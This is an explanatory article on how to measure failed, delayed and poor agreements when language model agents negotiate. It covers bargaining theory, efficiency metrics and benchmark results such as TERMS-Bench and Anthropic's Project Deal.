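# Measuring inefficient bargaining breakdown among language model agents

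## What an inefficient bargaining breakdown is

An inefficient bargaining breakdown is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though some deal would have left both parties better off. Economists have long studied such breakdowns in strikes, lawsuits and failed sales, and experimenters have staged them in laboratory bargaining games for decades. Since 2023, researchers have run the same games between language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The basic concepts do not depend on who is bargaining, and the sale of a single object illustrates most of them.

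### One sale and two limits

Suppose a woman will sell her desk for 60 dollars or more, and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each can accept without being worse off than with no deal. At a price of 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. At 90, the seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10. The total gain from a deal, called the surplus, is 40 dollars in both cases because the price only changes how the two of them split it.

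Economists measure the surplus against what each party gets if the talks fail, which they call the disagreement payoff. Here the seller would keep her desk and the buyer would keep his money, so both payoffs count as zero. But if a shop down the road offers the buyer an identical desk for 90, his disagreement payoff is 10. His reservation price drops to 90, and the surplus from dealing with this seller shrinks to 30. A good alternative improves the buyer's bargaining position and also reduces what is lost if the talks fail.

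If a seller will accept no less than 60 dollars and a buyer will pay no more than 100, any price in between leaves both better off, so the case is feasible. If they don't reach a deal, they forgo a combined gain of 40 dollars, and the breakdown is inefficient.

If the limits are swapped, so that the seller wants at least 100 and the buyer will pay at most 60, no price suits both. At 80, each would lose 20. Walking away is the right result, called a justified no-deal, and any agreement would be a loss-making deal for at least one side. A count of agreements is therefore a poor measure of bargaining skill, since a negotiator who agreed to everything would have a perfect deal rate while steadily losing money. The breakdown rate is more useful. It is the number of inefficient breakdowns divided by the number of feasible cases, so it excludes cases where no price suits both sides. Calculating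 it requires knowing both reservation prices, which is seldom possible outside a laboratory.

### No deal, a late deal, a poor deal

Walking away from a feasible case wastes the whole surplus. Parties can also waste part of it and still shake hands.

Parties can lose value by taking too long to agree. Theorists usually represent the cost of waiting with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it is delayed by one round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 40 dollars available in the first round are worth 36 in the second and 32.40 in the third. Parties who settle in the third round have lost 7.60 dollars between them, and a count of deals would not show that loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on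 average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the available surplus. The size of that loss depends on the discount factors that Liang and Xu chose, and they treat the estimate as a stress test. When delay is ignored, the models captured 95.4% of the surplus. The weakest group of models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of its negotiations.

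The other way is to agree on terms that both parties could improve on. This requires a second issue besides price, because any change in price alone that helps one side hurts the other. Say the seller and buyer of the desk agree on 80 dollars with delivery today, for a gain of 20 each. Delivery next week would save the seller 10, since she could borrow a van, and would cost the buyer only 2 in inconvenience. At 76 dollars with delivery next week, the seller would gain 26 and the buyer 22, raising the surplus from 40 to 48, but neither is likely to find out that they missed this better deal. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no change could help one party without hurting the other, so the first agreement is not Pareto optimal.

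This kind of waste also occurs in real markets. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* describes large losses from failed bargaining over used cars at auction houses, where the cars tend to sell for $6,000 to $10,000. Measuring the different kinds of waste on one scale of efficiency is a separate problem with its own formulas.

### The puzzle attributed to Hicks

Economists have mostly looked at strikes to study why sensible people fail to make a deal that would benefit them both. In a strike, the workers lose wages and the firm loses output, and it ends with a contract that the two sides could have signed on the first day. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on why strikes are hard for a theory to explain. If a theory could predict when a strike will occur and how it will end, the parties could agree to that ending in advance and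 avoid the losses.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the desk both foresee that a long quarrel would end at a price of 85 and cost each of them 5 in time and trouble. The seller expects to gain 20 from quarrelling (85, less 60, less 5), so she would do better with any price above 80 today. The buyer expects to gain 10 (100, less 85, less 5), so he would do better with any price below 90. Both therefore prefer any price between 80 and 90 to the quarrel. The width of that range, 10, equals the combined cost of the quarrel. So the more a dispute would cost, the wider the range of prices that both parties prefer to it, and the odder it looks when they fail to avoid it.

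Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, call this Hicks' paradox, after the British economist John Hicks. Hicks thought that most strikes were "doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Why the current strike wave is not a 1970s re-enactment*, Hicks argued that the parties could avoid a strike if each knew the other's true costs. But each has a reason to hide its costs, and Hicks expected longer talks and conciliation to help by bringing out the facts. Kennan credits Hicks with a second explanation, in which a union strikes to maintain a reputation for toughness. The strike causes a loss now but may lead to better terms later.

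Breakdowns can still occur under the paradox, but an explanation of one has to identify what kept the parties from foreseeing the outcome, or from settling on it once they had. Observing that the workers wanted more than the firm would pay is not enough. Chun and colleagues criticize a well-known 1969 model by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson on this ground. In that model, the wage that workers will accept falls along a fixed schedule as a strike continues, and the firm chooses its best response. Strikes occur in the model only because the workers have no choice in the matter.

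That objection is weaker against an explanation of how language models bargain. A model may not choose its demands optimally. If it has a fixed habit of conceding too slowly, that habit would be a real cause of breakdown, and an experimenter could measure it.

### What might cause a breakdown

Private information has been the leading explanation since the 1980s. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, reason that parties who do not know each other's reservation prices have to learn about each other, that each gains by misstating the truth, and that a costly dispute may be the only believable way to show a strong position. (By a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, some loss is unavoidable when the parties cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.)

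Delay and deadlines are another cause, because a party that waits for a better offer lets the surplus shrink and may run out of time. Fairness can also stop a deal, either because one side rejects a profitable offer as too unequal or because the two sides disagree about what an equal one would be. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Sunstein, 2012) proposes self-serving bias as an explanation for impasse. Firm demands lead to breakdown when each side commits to its demand in the hope that the other will give way, and neither does. Finally, the parties may fail to find the deal, which can easily happen when they have several issues to combine.

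An observer can rarely tell from outcomes alone which of these caused a breakdown. Chun and colleagues point out that parties with different information are hard to distinguish from parties who started with different beliefs, although the first may be rational and the second may in effect be making a mistake. A breakdown also doesn't prove that anyone was hiding information. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer model a union that decides in each period whether to strike while wage talks continue. They show that several periods of strikes can precede a settlement even when both sides are rational and fully informed. The game has more than one equilibrium, and either side may keep to the pattern of strikes because ending it early could lead to an equilibrium that is worse for that side. Experiments can help separate these causes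 because the experimenter decides what each party knows and can change one condition at a time.

### Why the question now concerns language models

People have begun to let software agents bargain for them. An agent here is a language model with a role, a goal and the power to make and accept offers. *FishBargain (2025)* describes one that haggles for individual sellers who lack the time or skill to do so themselves on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand platform. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents are taking on more tasks in markets and predicts that real-world dealings between agents will soon increase. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has an interest in that increase, but it has also run one of the few trials in which agents on both sides traded real goods.

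Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial, which the company ran with its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a workplace chat channel. After the interview, employees could not steer their agents, and the agents did not ask them to approve deals. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

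An item may go unsold because nobody wanted it at any price the owner would accept, so an unsold item is not necessarily a failed negotiation. Anthropic had sellers' minimum prices and had asked buyers what they would pay, so it had much of the data needed to identify cases where some price would have suited both sides. Its account does not include a count of these cases, and a breakdown rate cannot be calculated from the published totals.

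Anthropic's market offers an indirect clue about missed trades. Anthropic ran it four times with the same employees, twice using only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and twice mixing in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents closed 782 deals over the four runs, and 161 items sold at least twice. Even if all 161 had sold four times, they would account for only 644 deals. Assuming one item per deal, at least 138 items must have sold in only one run. Some of these were probably missed trades in the other three. Others may have gone unsold because the likely buyer's agent had spent its budget elsewhere. In some cases the one sale may have been the error, since at least one agent made a poor purchase, a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had.

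The mixed runs also support this conclusion, but only weakly. Employees with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent, but a stronger agent may make a sale that a weaker one would otherwise have made, which leaves the total number of deals unchanged. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was a weak test of hard bargaining because colleagues were trading items such as ping-pong balls with the company's money, and Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive.

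Companies have gone further with suppliers. Walmart has more than 100,000 of them, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, and about 20% had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes a three-month pilot that began in Canada in January 2021, in which a scripted chatbot from the firm Pactum bargained with human suppliers. Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the scenarios, and the company had to specify in advance which concessions it would trade for what. The chatbot sought discounts or more time to pay, and could offer longer notice before Walmart ended a contract. This is the same kind of trade across issues as in the example of the van and the delivery date.

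Walmart has since given its AI more authority. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that the AI now negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, whereas at the shipping company Maersk a human expert still approves the final agreement. Liang and Xu write that Pactum's agents at Walmart now run on language models and cover thousands of suppliers.

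The pilot is the better-documented case. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers who took part, in 11 days on average, and Walmart had hoped for 20%. That leaves about 32 suppliers without a deal. Some of them may have had nothing to gain from any terms Walmart would offer. Others may have given up because of the chatbot itself. Several suppliers would have preferred to talk face to face, and some disliked that the script did not let them return to an earlier step, which could easily block a workable deal. The interviews that Harvard Business Review cites, in which 83% found the system easy to use, were with suppliers whose negotiations had succeeded. The 64% is the share of all negotiations that ended in a deal, including any where no deal was feasible. Nobody has published the reservation terms of the other 32 suppliers, so the share of feasible deals that the chatbot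 missed could be anywhere from none to more than a third.

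## Scoring failed, late and poor agreements

An experimenter who sets both reservation prices knows which cases are feasible before the talks begin, so she can avoid the ambiguity of Walmart's 64% figure. She still has to choose which outcomes to count and what to divide the count by.

### The measures and their denominators

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown rate | Feasible cases that end without a deal | All feasible cases |
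| Efficiency | Surplus realised in feasible cases, after the cost of delay | Surplus available in those cases |
| Loss-making deal rate | Deals that leave at least one party worse off than no deal | All deals |
| False agreement rate | Infeasible cases that end in a deal | All infeasible cases |

Efficiency needs a formula. For each feasible case, let S be the surplus available and V the joint gain from the deal that the parties signed, or zero if they signed none. Let t be the round in which they signed and δ the discount factor. Then:

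efficiency = (sum of δ^(t−1) × V) ÷ (sum of S)

The exponent is t − 1 because a deal in the first round loses nothing to delay.

Suppose agents negotiate 150 desk sales, of which 100 are feasible and 50 are not. They close 90 of the feasible sales, but in three of these the price falls outside the range that suits both sides. They also close five of the infeasible ones. The breakdown rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Eight of the 95 deals, or 8.4%, leave at least one side with a loss, and the false agreement rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Dividing the eight loss-making deals by all 150 negotiations instead gives 5.3%. Liang and Xu's figure of 19.2% for their weakest models is also a share of all negotiations, so it isn't comparable with a share of deals.

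An efficient deal can still lose money for one side. If a buyer whose limit is 100 dollars pays 110 for the desk, he loses 10 and the seller gains 50. Their joint gain is still 40, so the sale scores 100% on efficiency although the buyer should have walked away.

Efficiency and the breakdown rate can also diverge when some negotiations have a larger surplus than others. If a negotiation with a surplus of 190 dollars succeeds and one with a surplus of 10 dollars fails, the breakdown rate is 50%, but the parties have realised 95% of the money available. A company that cares about total profit would look at efficiency, while a researcher who wants to know how often agents miss a deal would look at the breakdown rate.

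### Why a pooled deal rate cannot be interpreted

The agents in the example made 95 deals in 150 negotiations, a pooled deal rate of 63%. Another pair could reach the same rate by closing 60 of the 100 feasible sales and 35 of the 50 infeasible ones. Their breakdown rate would be 40%, and they would sign a loss-making deal in 70% of the infeasible negotiations. Perfect agents would close all 100 feasible sales and none of the infeasible ones, which gives a pooled deal rate of 67%.

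The arithmetic behind this is short. If f is the share of cases that are feasible, b the breakdown rate and a the false agreement rate, then:

pooled deal rate = f × (1 − b) + (1 − f) × a

One observed number cannot determine both b and a, and outside a laboratory f is usually unknown too. The pooled rate also changes with the mix of cases, even if the agents behave the same way. If 90% of the sales were feasible instead of two-thirds, the original agents would score 82%.

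One third of the cases in TERMS-Bench, a negotiation test for language models published in May 2026, are infeasible by design. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports deal rates both with and without these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 reached agreement in 65.4% of all cases, which looks mediocre, but in 98.2% of the feasible ones.

Figures from real markets nearly always pool negotiations where a deal was possible with those where it wasn't. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) reviews the research on failed negotiations and cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended without a deal. That is good evidence that failure is common but, as with Walmart's suppliers, it doesn't show how many of the pairs that failed had a price both sides would have accepted.

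### Dividing up the lost surplus

Suppose 100 feasible negotiations each offer a surplus of 40 dollars if the parties settle at once on the best possible terms. The discount factor is 0.9. Ninety of the negotiations close, all in round 3 and on terms worth 95% of the best joint value.

| | Surplus remaining | Loss | Loss as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | $4,000 | | |
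| Ten negotiations fail | $3,600 | $400 | 10 points |
| Terms are worth 95% of the best | $3,420 | $180 | 4.5 points |
| Two rounds of delay at 0.9 | $2,770 | $650 | 16.2 points |

Efficiency is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.81, or about 69%. Reporting only the 90% deal rate would leave out about two-thirds of the loss.

The sizes of the separate losses depend partly on the order of the calculation. If the analyst subtracts delay before poor terms, the loss from delay is 17.1 points and the loss from poor terms is 3.6, but the total stays the same. It makes sense to subtract breakdown first, since a failed negotiation has no terms or signing date to score. The order of the other two is a convention, and an author should state it. The simple multiplication works only because all the cases are the same size and close in the same round. With real data, the analyst has to apply the formula case by case.

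The loss from delay deserves more suspicion than the other two losses because the experimenter usually picks the discount factor, as Liang and Xu did. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same two rounds of delay would lower efficiency by 1.7 points. The number of rounds and the undiscounted efficiency (here 85.5%) are therefore worth reporting next to the discounted figure.

### How a negotiation can end without a deal

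Some recorded failures are not bargaining failures. The clearest case is a party that walks away, having decided that it would do better without a deal than with the offers it expects. That decision may be right or wrong.

A turn limit is more ambiguous, because the parties may have been one message away from settling, in which case a higher limit would have produced a lower breakdown rate. A time limit adds another complication, because a model's reply time depends on how busy the server is as well as on how long the model reasons. TERMS-Bench allows 180 seconds for each call to a model and retries up to three times. A negotiation that stops because a server did not answer should count as missing data.

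Many experiments require a model to reply in a fixed format, such as separate fields for a decision, a price and a message, so that software can turn the reply into a move. The experimenter needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format, and that rule can affect the results. In TERMS-Bench, the software accepts the standing offer on the model's behalf if it is at least as good as walking away, and otherwise offers the model's reservation price. This tends to turn format errors into deals, whereas a stricter rule would count them as failures. The choice made little difference here, since the ten models with a published breakdown of errors produced no invalid moves, but it could matter a great deal with weaker models.

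The remaining possibility is that the parties agreed but the software failed to detect it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) checked for this directly. Two copies of a small Llama model, from Meta's family of downloadable models, had to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference, so every case was feasible. In one condition the agents talked freely, and a program searched their messages for the word "ACCEPT" and for a division of the goods.

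The program recorded 27 agreements in 30 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failures. In one, the agents had settled on a division but never used the required word. In another, an agent had written the word on the same line as the division, but the program recognized it only on its own line. In the third, an agent had said it accepted its own counter-offer, which was real confusion by the model. Two of the three failures were therefore deals, and the true success rate was about 97% instead of 90%. An earlier run, with a worse version of the program, had recorded only 70%. Chance may explain part of that difference because the two runs produced different conversations.

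This audit covered only three transcripts, all recorded failures from one model, so it would not have revealed whether the program had also mistaken some unfinished talks for agreements. Even so, it casts doubt on any comparison between free conversation and structured offers. When Albayaydh and Zhao made the agents use fixed message fields, the success rate rose from 90% to 100%, but most of this apparent improvement came from better record-keeping.

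The error also affected efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao report a mean of 0.753 for the recorded agreements and 0.678 when the three failures count as zero. They could not score the two missed deals because their logs did not record which valuations the agents had in each trial. If those deals were of average quality, the correct mean over all trials would be about 0.73.

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a harder task, in which three agents had six rounds to agree on how to divide five jobs. The agents succeeded once in 24 trials before the researchers ran out of access to the model. The task may have been too hard for a small model. The test may also have been at fault, since it required all three agents to give exactly the same assignment in a strict format. The researchers had not saved the conversations, so they could only guess at the cause from their code, and they report the result as a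 failed experiment.

Having agents accept by calling a function instead of writing a sentence removes most of this ambiguity, but it also removes some of the conversation that a researcher may want to study. When agents talk freely, a person should read every recorded failure and a sample of the recorded deals.

### TERMS-Bench

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, a failure may be due to either copy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having a computer program play the other side. The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A formula gives the probability that the program accepts an offer. Otherwise, it usually makes a counter-offer that moves part of the way towards its reservation price, though after a few rounds it may walk away from an offer it could not profitably accept. A language model puts these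 moves into words but cannot change them.

Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price, half as buyer and half as seller. The table below covers some of them and two simple rules under which each offer moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the negotiator's limit. GLM-5.1 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro come from the Chinese companies Zhipu and ByteDance, and GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024.

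| Agent | Breakdown rate | Share of surplus captured, all feasible cases | Share captured, closed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.9% | 68.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.1% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 18.9% | 36.3% |
| Rule: concede 30% | 0.1% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Rule: concede 1% | 7.8% | 27.3% | 29.6% |

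Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the feasible cases. Doubao had the highest deal rate but one of the worst financial results, because it gave away almost half the surplus.

Zhang and colleagues call the share of surplus a model captures "surplus efficiency", but it measures how well one side did. Because the parties bargained over a single price and delay had no cost, any surplus the model failed to capture in a closed deal went to its opponent rather than being wasted. By the joint measure, Doubao was slightly more efficient than Claude Opus 4.6. A company choosing an agent to bargain for it would prefer Claude, but a marketplace designer would have little reason to prefer either.

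The low breakdown rates are partly due to the opponent program's willingness to concede. Even a very stubborn rule that concedes 1% at a time closed 92% of feasible cases, mostly by waiting for the program to concede and then accepting. Two stubborn language models might do much worse against each other. TERMS-Bench shows that most models current in spring 2026 could accept a deal when a reasonably flexible opponent offered one, but that GPT-4o-mini often couldn't.

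Zhang and colleagues compared each model's earnings with those of a computed strategy that knew the program's rules, and then told some of the models the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance. This closed the whole earnings gap for Claude Opus 4.7 but almost none of it for GPT-4o-mini, which evidently could not use the information. All 13 models captured 1 to 7 percentage points less when the opponent's friendly or threatening messages accurately hinted at its stance than when its messages were neutral.

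The test also measures whether agents leave when no good deal exists. Their false agreement rates were almost perfect. Twelve models signed no deals in 600 infeasible cases, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus signed one. However, the scripted opponent never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a deal was possible only if the model went beyond its own. Qwen offered or accepted a price beyond its limit in 37 of the 600 cases, and the opponent's limit prevented a deal in all but one. More of those offers could have become loss-making deals if the opponent had been as willing to exceed its limit.

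In infeasible cases, the share in which the model itself walked away ranged from 6% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 walked away from at most 8% of them, and in the rest it kept negotiating until the program ended the talks. TERMS-Bench does not penalize delay, so the model lost nothing by continuing, but two agents that both did this would keep bargaining until they reached the turn limit. GPT-4o-mini walked away from every infeasible case, but also from nearly half the feasible ones, so its 100% reflects a general readiness to quit at least as much as good judgement. An exit rate in infeasible cases therefore means little without the exit rate in feasible cases.

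Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eleven of the models and price histories for real products sold on Amazon. None of the models signed a deal in an infeasible case, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that product details make such cases easier to recognise. The evidence for this is thin, because they compare the absence of false agreements in the new test with the varied exit rates in the old one, where false agreements were also almost absent. The more useful result is that GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus fell from 19% to 9%. Workable prices typically covered about 1% of the permitted range in the Amazon cases, instead of 25%, so a weak bargainer was less likely to reach one by luck.

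### How many trials are enough

Agents that show no breakdowns in 100 feasible cases may still fail occasionally. If the true breakdown rate were 3%, 100 independent cases would show no breakdowns about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The usual 95% confidence range therefore extends from zero to about 3%. When no breakdowns are observed, the upper end is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

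Albayaydh and Zhao's perfect score for structured offers in 30 trials is compatible with a true breakdown rate of nearly 10%. Their corrected result for free conversation, one failure in 30, is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%, so these data cannot establish that either method is more reliable. TERMS-Bench provides stronger evidence because it has 1,200 feasible and 600 infeasible cases for each model. Most models signed no deals in the infeasible cases, which rules out a false agreement rate much above 0.5% for each of those models, at least against that opponent.

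Comparing two low breakdown rates takes a lot of data. A researcher needs roughly 1,100 feasible cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Repeated runs of a language model may not be, so new scenarios are more informative than repeats. Suppose a researcher runs ten scenarios ten times each, and the model behaves identically every time it meets the same scenario. Her 100 transcripts amount to only ten observations, and finding no failures in them would be compatible with failure in up to 26% of scenarios.

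A larger sample doesn't correct for misread transcripts either. If agents fail to agree in 1% of cases and the software misses 2% of real agreements, the recorded breakdown rate will settle at about 3%. As models improve and true failures become rare, these scoring errors can easily make up most of the recorded breakdowns.

### Closed deals and missing failures

Many negotiation studies report the average result of the deals that closed, which overstates the performance of any agent that gets good terms by risking a breakdown. Suppose one agent closes all 100 of its cases and gains $20 in each, while a tougher agent closes 60 of 100 and gains $28 in each. The tougher agent's average gain on closed deals is 40% higher, but over all 100 cases it earns $1,680, while the other agent earns $2,000.

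GLM-5.1 shows a milder version of this in TERMS-Bench. It ranks first when only closed deals are scored and second when its failures are included. In closed deals, it captured 11.5 percentage points more of the surplus as a seller than as a buyer, but it closed only 90% of feasible cases as a seller and all of them as a buyer. With failures included, its advantage as a seller was under 4 points.

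Researchers who study human negotiators call a failed negotiation an impasse, and they have argued for decades about how to score one. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, considered impasse rates alongside Pareto efficiency as measures of outcome. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, Tripp and Sondak advised scoring each party in an impasse at the value of its alternative or its reservation price if the instructions stated one, and otherwise treating the outcome as missing. Scoring impasses at these stated values agrees with the efficiency formula above, in which a failed negotiation adds nothing to the surplus realised. Treating the other impasses as missing brings back the bias towards closed deals, though it is hard to see what number an analyst could justify without a stated alternative.

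Few researchers took the advice. Schweinsberg and colleagues coded 1,015 studies and found that 58% did not mention impasses in their results. In another 98 studies, the researchers left impasses out of the analysis. Schweinsberg and colleagues also cite an older survey of 34 studies, which found 15 that gave failed negotiations a midpoint score, as if the parties had met halfway. In a price-only negotiation, this would credit the parties with the whole surplus when they had captured none of it.

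Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend reporting the number of impasses in each condition, testing whether the condition predicts impasses, and giving average results with and without them. Studies of language models could easily do all of this, because the experimenter assigns the reservation prices and so knows the exact value to enter for a failed negotiation.

The instructions given to negotiators can also reduce the number of failures. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe two experiments with American and Taiwanese negotiators. In the first, 29% of negotiations ended in impasse. To reduce impasses in the second, the researchers added a statement that the goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, with a minimum number of points, and one negotiation in 87 failed. The two experiments used different participants, so the wording may not account for the entire drop.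 A prompt that tells a language model to reach a deal could likewise prevent the breakdowns that an evaluation is meant to measure.

Schweinsberg and colleagues also object to treating every impasse in a feasible case as a mistake. They distinguish impasses that both sides want, impasses that one side forces on the other, and impasses that neither wants. When they surveyed people about their most recent failed negotiation, 17% described the first kind, 39% the second and 44% the third. A seller may, like the striking union in Hicks's second explanation, want a reputation for toughness with later buyers. If that reputation is worth more to her than the sale, her true reservation price is higher than it appears, and the case may not be feasible. An experimenter can rule out this motive by running language models in a single negotiation with no later buyers. The experimenter can then call a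 breakdown inefficient, but only by the payoffs assigned in the experiment. A model may act on something else, such as a sense of fairness.

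## Private information and missed trades

A seller who would accept 60 dollars for her desk has good reason to keep that to herself. If the buyer knew her limit, he could offer 61 and she would gain almost nothing. So she asks for 85, and a buyer who would pay 100 opens at 50 for the same reason. Economists call this shading. It gets the seller a better price when the buyer's limit is high, but she doesn't know his limit. If it is 80 and she holds out for 85, they lose a sale that would have been worth 20 dollars to them jointly.

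### Why honesty does not pay

In the simplest version of the problem, the buyer and the seller each write down one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose the seller plans to ask for 60, her true limit. Raising the ask to 62 would add a dollar to the price in every sale that still went through. She would lose the sales to buyers who bid between 60 and 62, but those sales would have earned her a dollar at most. Shading her ask a little therefore costs her almost nothing. As she raises the ask further, the sales she loses become more valuable, and at some point raising it by another dollar is not worth the risk of losing a sale.

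Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, point out that both sides could do better if both named their true limits, since every worthwhile sale would then go through. But mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because one side can gain by changing its strategy alone. For example, a seller who faces an honest buyer gains by overstating the lowest price it would accept.

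### A sealed-bid game with an exact answer

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. Take the case where the buyer's limit v and the seller's limit c are independent, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides know this. In one equilibrium, each price is a straight-line function of the limit behind it:

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

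The seller's formula comes from the trade-off described above. Under the buyer's formula, his bids spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises her ask s slightly, she gains half of the increase on every bid above s, which is a range of length 3/4 − s. She loses the bids right at s, each of which would have earned her s − c. She should stop where the gain and the loss are equal:

(1/2)(3/4 − s) = s − c

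Solving for s gives her formula, and the same reasoning from the buyer's side gives his.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. On a scale of 0 to 100 dollars, the desk's seller (limit 60) asks for 65 and the buyer (limit 100) bids 75, so they trade at 70. A buyer with a limit of 80 would bid 61.67, which is below the ask, so the sale would fail.

Half of all pairs are feasible. Trade occurs only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which has probability (3/4)²/2, or 9/32. So 9/16 of feasible pairs trade and 7/16, about 44%, break down. The share of surplus lost is much smaller, because the trades that fail are those with gains below 1/4. The available surplus averages 1/6 per pair (counting infeasible pairs as zero) and the realised surplus averages 9/64. Efficiency is therefore 27/32, which means the parties lose about 16% of the available surplus.

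Agents can fail to trade in 44% of feasible cases even when each is doing as well as it can against the other, so that rate alone doesn't show that they cannot bargain. A breakdown rate is hard to judge without a benchmark, and the benchmark changes with the range of possible limits. Parco and Murphy work through a version where sellers' limits run from 0 to 100 and buyers' from 0 to 200. A sale then requires the buyer's limit to exceed the seller's by at least 50, so a third of feasible cases fail and the parties lose 11% of the surplus.

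The game also has infinitely many other equilibria. When limits range from 0 to 1, there is one in which both sides refuse to trade at any price except 1/2. Half of the feasible trades then fail, and the parties lose 25% of the surplus. Theory can establish how much loss is unavoidable, but it does not give a single breakdown rate for rational agents.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Different rules might seem able to prevent these losses. The buyer and seller could talk first, or make several offers, or hire a mediator. Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rules can eliminate the loss under the following conditions:

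- One seller has one indivisible object, and one buyer wants it.
- Each knows only his or her own limit, and the two limits are independent.
- Both know the range and the probabilities of the other's limit, which can take any value in that range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a worthwhile sale is possible but not certain.
- Both care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these conditions, no rules have an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless someone expects to lose by taking part or an outsider adds money. The result covers every form of bargaining, including free conversation, because a mediator who asked both sides for their limits could reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium while giving them no reason to lie. The proof therefore only has to show that no such mediator could succeed. For limits spread evenly between 0 and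 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no rules can exceed the 84% efficiency of the straight-line equilibrium.

In the desk example, the buyer has no reason to bid below his limit only if his bid doesn't affect what he pays, so he should pay the seller's limit of 60 dollars. For the same reason, the seller should receive the buyer's limit of 100 dollars. Somebody else then has to supply the 40-dollar difference, which is the whole surplus.

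Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour proposed a bonus of this kind, and Parco and Murphy tested it with 40 students over 50 rounds. A buyer earned his limit minus the seller's ask, and a seller earned the buyer's bid minus her limit. A participant's own price affected only whether a sale took place, so honesty was the best strategy whatever the other side did. The students were told this plainly in the instructions but still shaded their prices. Some human shading is evidently habit, and a language model trained on human writing could have learned it.

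Applying the theorem to language models requires checking its conditions. It doesn't apply if every seller would accept 60 and every buyer would pay it, because a fixed price of 60 would then lose no sales. The theorem also assumes that both sides pursue their own advantage. Two agents that told each other the truth could close every feasible sale, but either could earn more by lying. A breakdown rate below the theoretical minimum is therefore consistent with the theorem and suggests that at least one agent is giving up money that a more selfish strategy would have kept.

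### What people do

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter tested the sealed-bid game in 1989. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) reviews this and later experiments and concludes that the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well when people can make only one offer. But in experiments such as those of Kathleen Valley and colleagues in 2002, where both sides had private information, people who talked face to face or exchanged messages disagreed less often than theory predicts. Since the theorem also covers conversation, people who exceeded its limit cannot all have fully exploited their private information.

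In 1991, Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher studied strikes through an experiment in which two people divided a sum of money. The sum could be one of two sizes, and only one of them knew which. They could write to each other freely. The uninformed player is like a union that does not know how profitable the firm is.

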